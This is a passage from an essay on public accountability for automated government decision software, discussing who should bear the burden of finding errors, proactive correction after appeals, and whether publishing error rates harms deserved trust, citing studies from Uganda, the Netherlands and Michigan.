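Letters, registers and rights of appeal all rely on someone outside government to act. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, wrote in support of a report by Open Rights Group, saying that individual members of the public must not bear the burden of finding and challenging harmful systems. She argued that government and its suppliers should be responsible for the software because government chose it.

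The later trial in Uganda supports her. If repeated visits from organisers didn't make citizens monitor their clinics more, a page on a government website seems unlikely to. The burden of monitoring is heaviest for people with the least time and money. An agency that has published everything can also tell people it has wronged that they should have read it.

This is a good argument against relying on transparency, but transparency is still useful because auditors, courts and advice charities need to know which systems exist. Claimants know things that no auditor does, such as when a job ended or who lives in the house. A sensible approach would be for the agency to look for faults in its rules and ask claimants only whether the facts about them are right.

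Governments could also shift more of the burden of errors onto the agency. When a successful appeal reveals a faulty rule, the law could require the agency to find everyone the rule affected and correct their cases without waiting for complaints. One person's appeal would then lead to corrections for thousands of others. Centrelink did not make such corrections when it lost cases about averaging.

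### Whether visible errors destroy deserved trust

Suppose an agency replaces officials who made 80,000 errors a year with software that makes 20,000. If the agency publishes the software's errors, newspapers may report them as a scandal, and ministers may bring back the officials. Citizens would then be worse off because the agency disclosed them. This fear has some basis, since bad advice and vivid accounts of AI's drawbacks both reduced trust in the experiments described earlier.

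Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) ran survey experiments in the Netherlands on automated decisions about visas and welfare fraud. Explaining the reasons for a decision did more for people's trust than giving outsiders access to the algorithm. The decisions were hypothetical, but the result supports explaining decisions in letters over publishing code.

In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its mistakes and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new compensation claims per patient later fell by about a third. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not have caused the drop, but there was no sign of the surge in claims that hospitals had feared.

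An agency can reduce the risk that citizens stop watching by publishing the officials' old error rate next to the software's, along with the number of people it has found and repaid after errors. Few agencies could do this today, because they never measured how often their officials were wrong. To have that figure, an agency needs to check a random sample of officials' decisions before the software replaces them.
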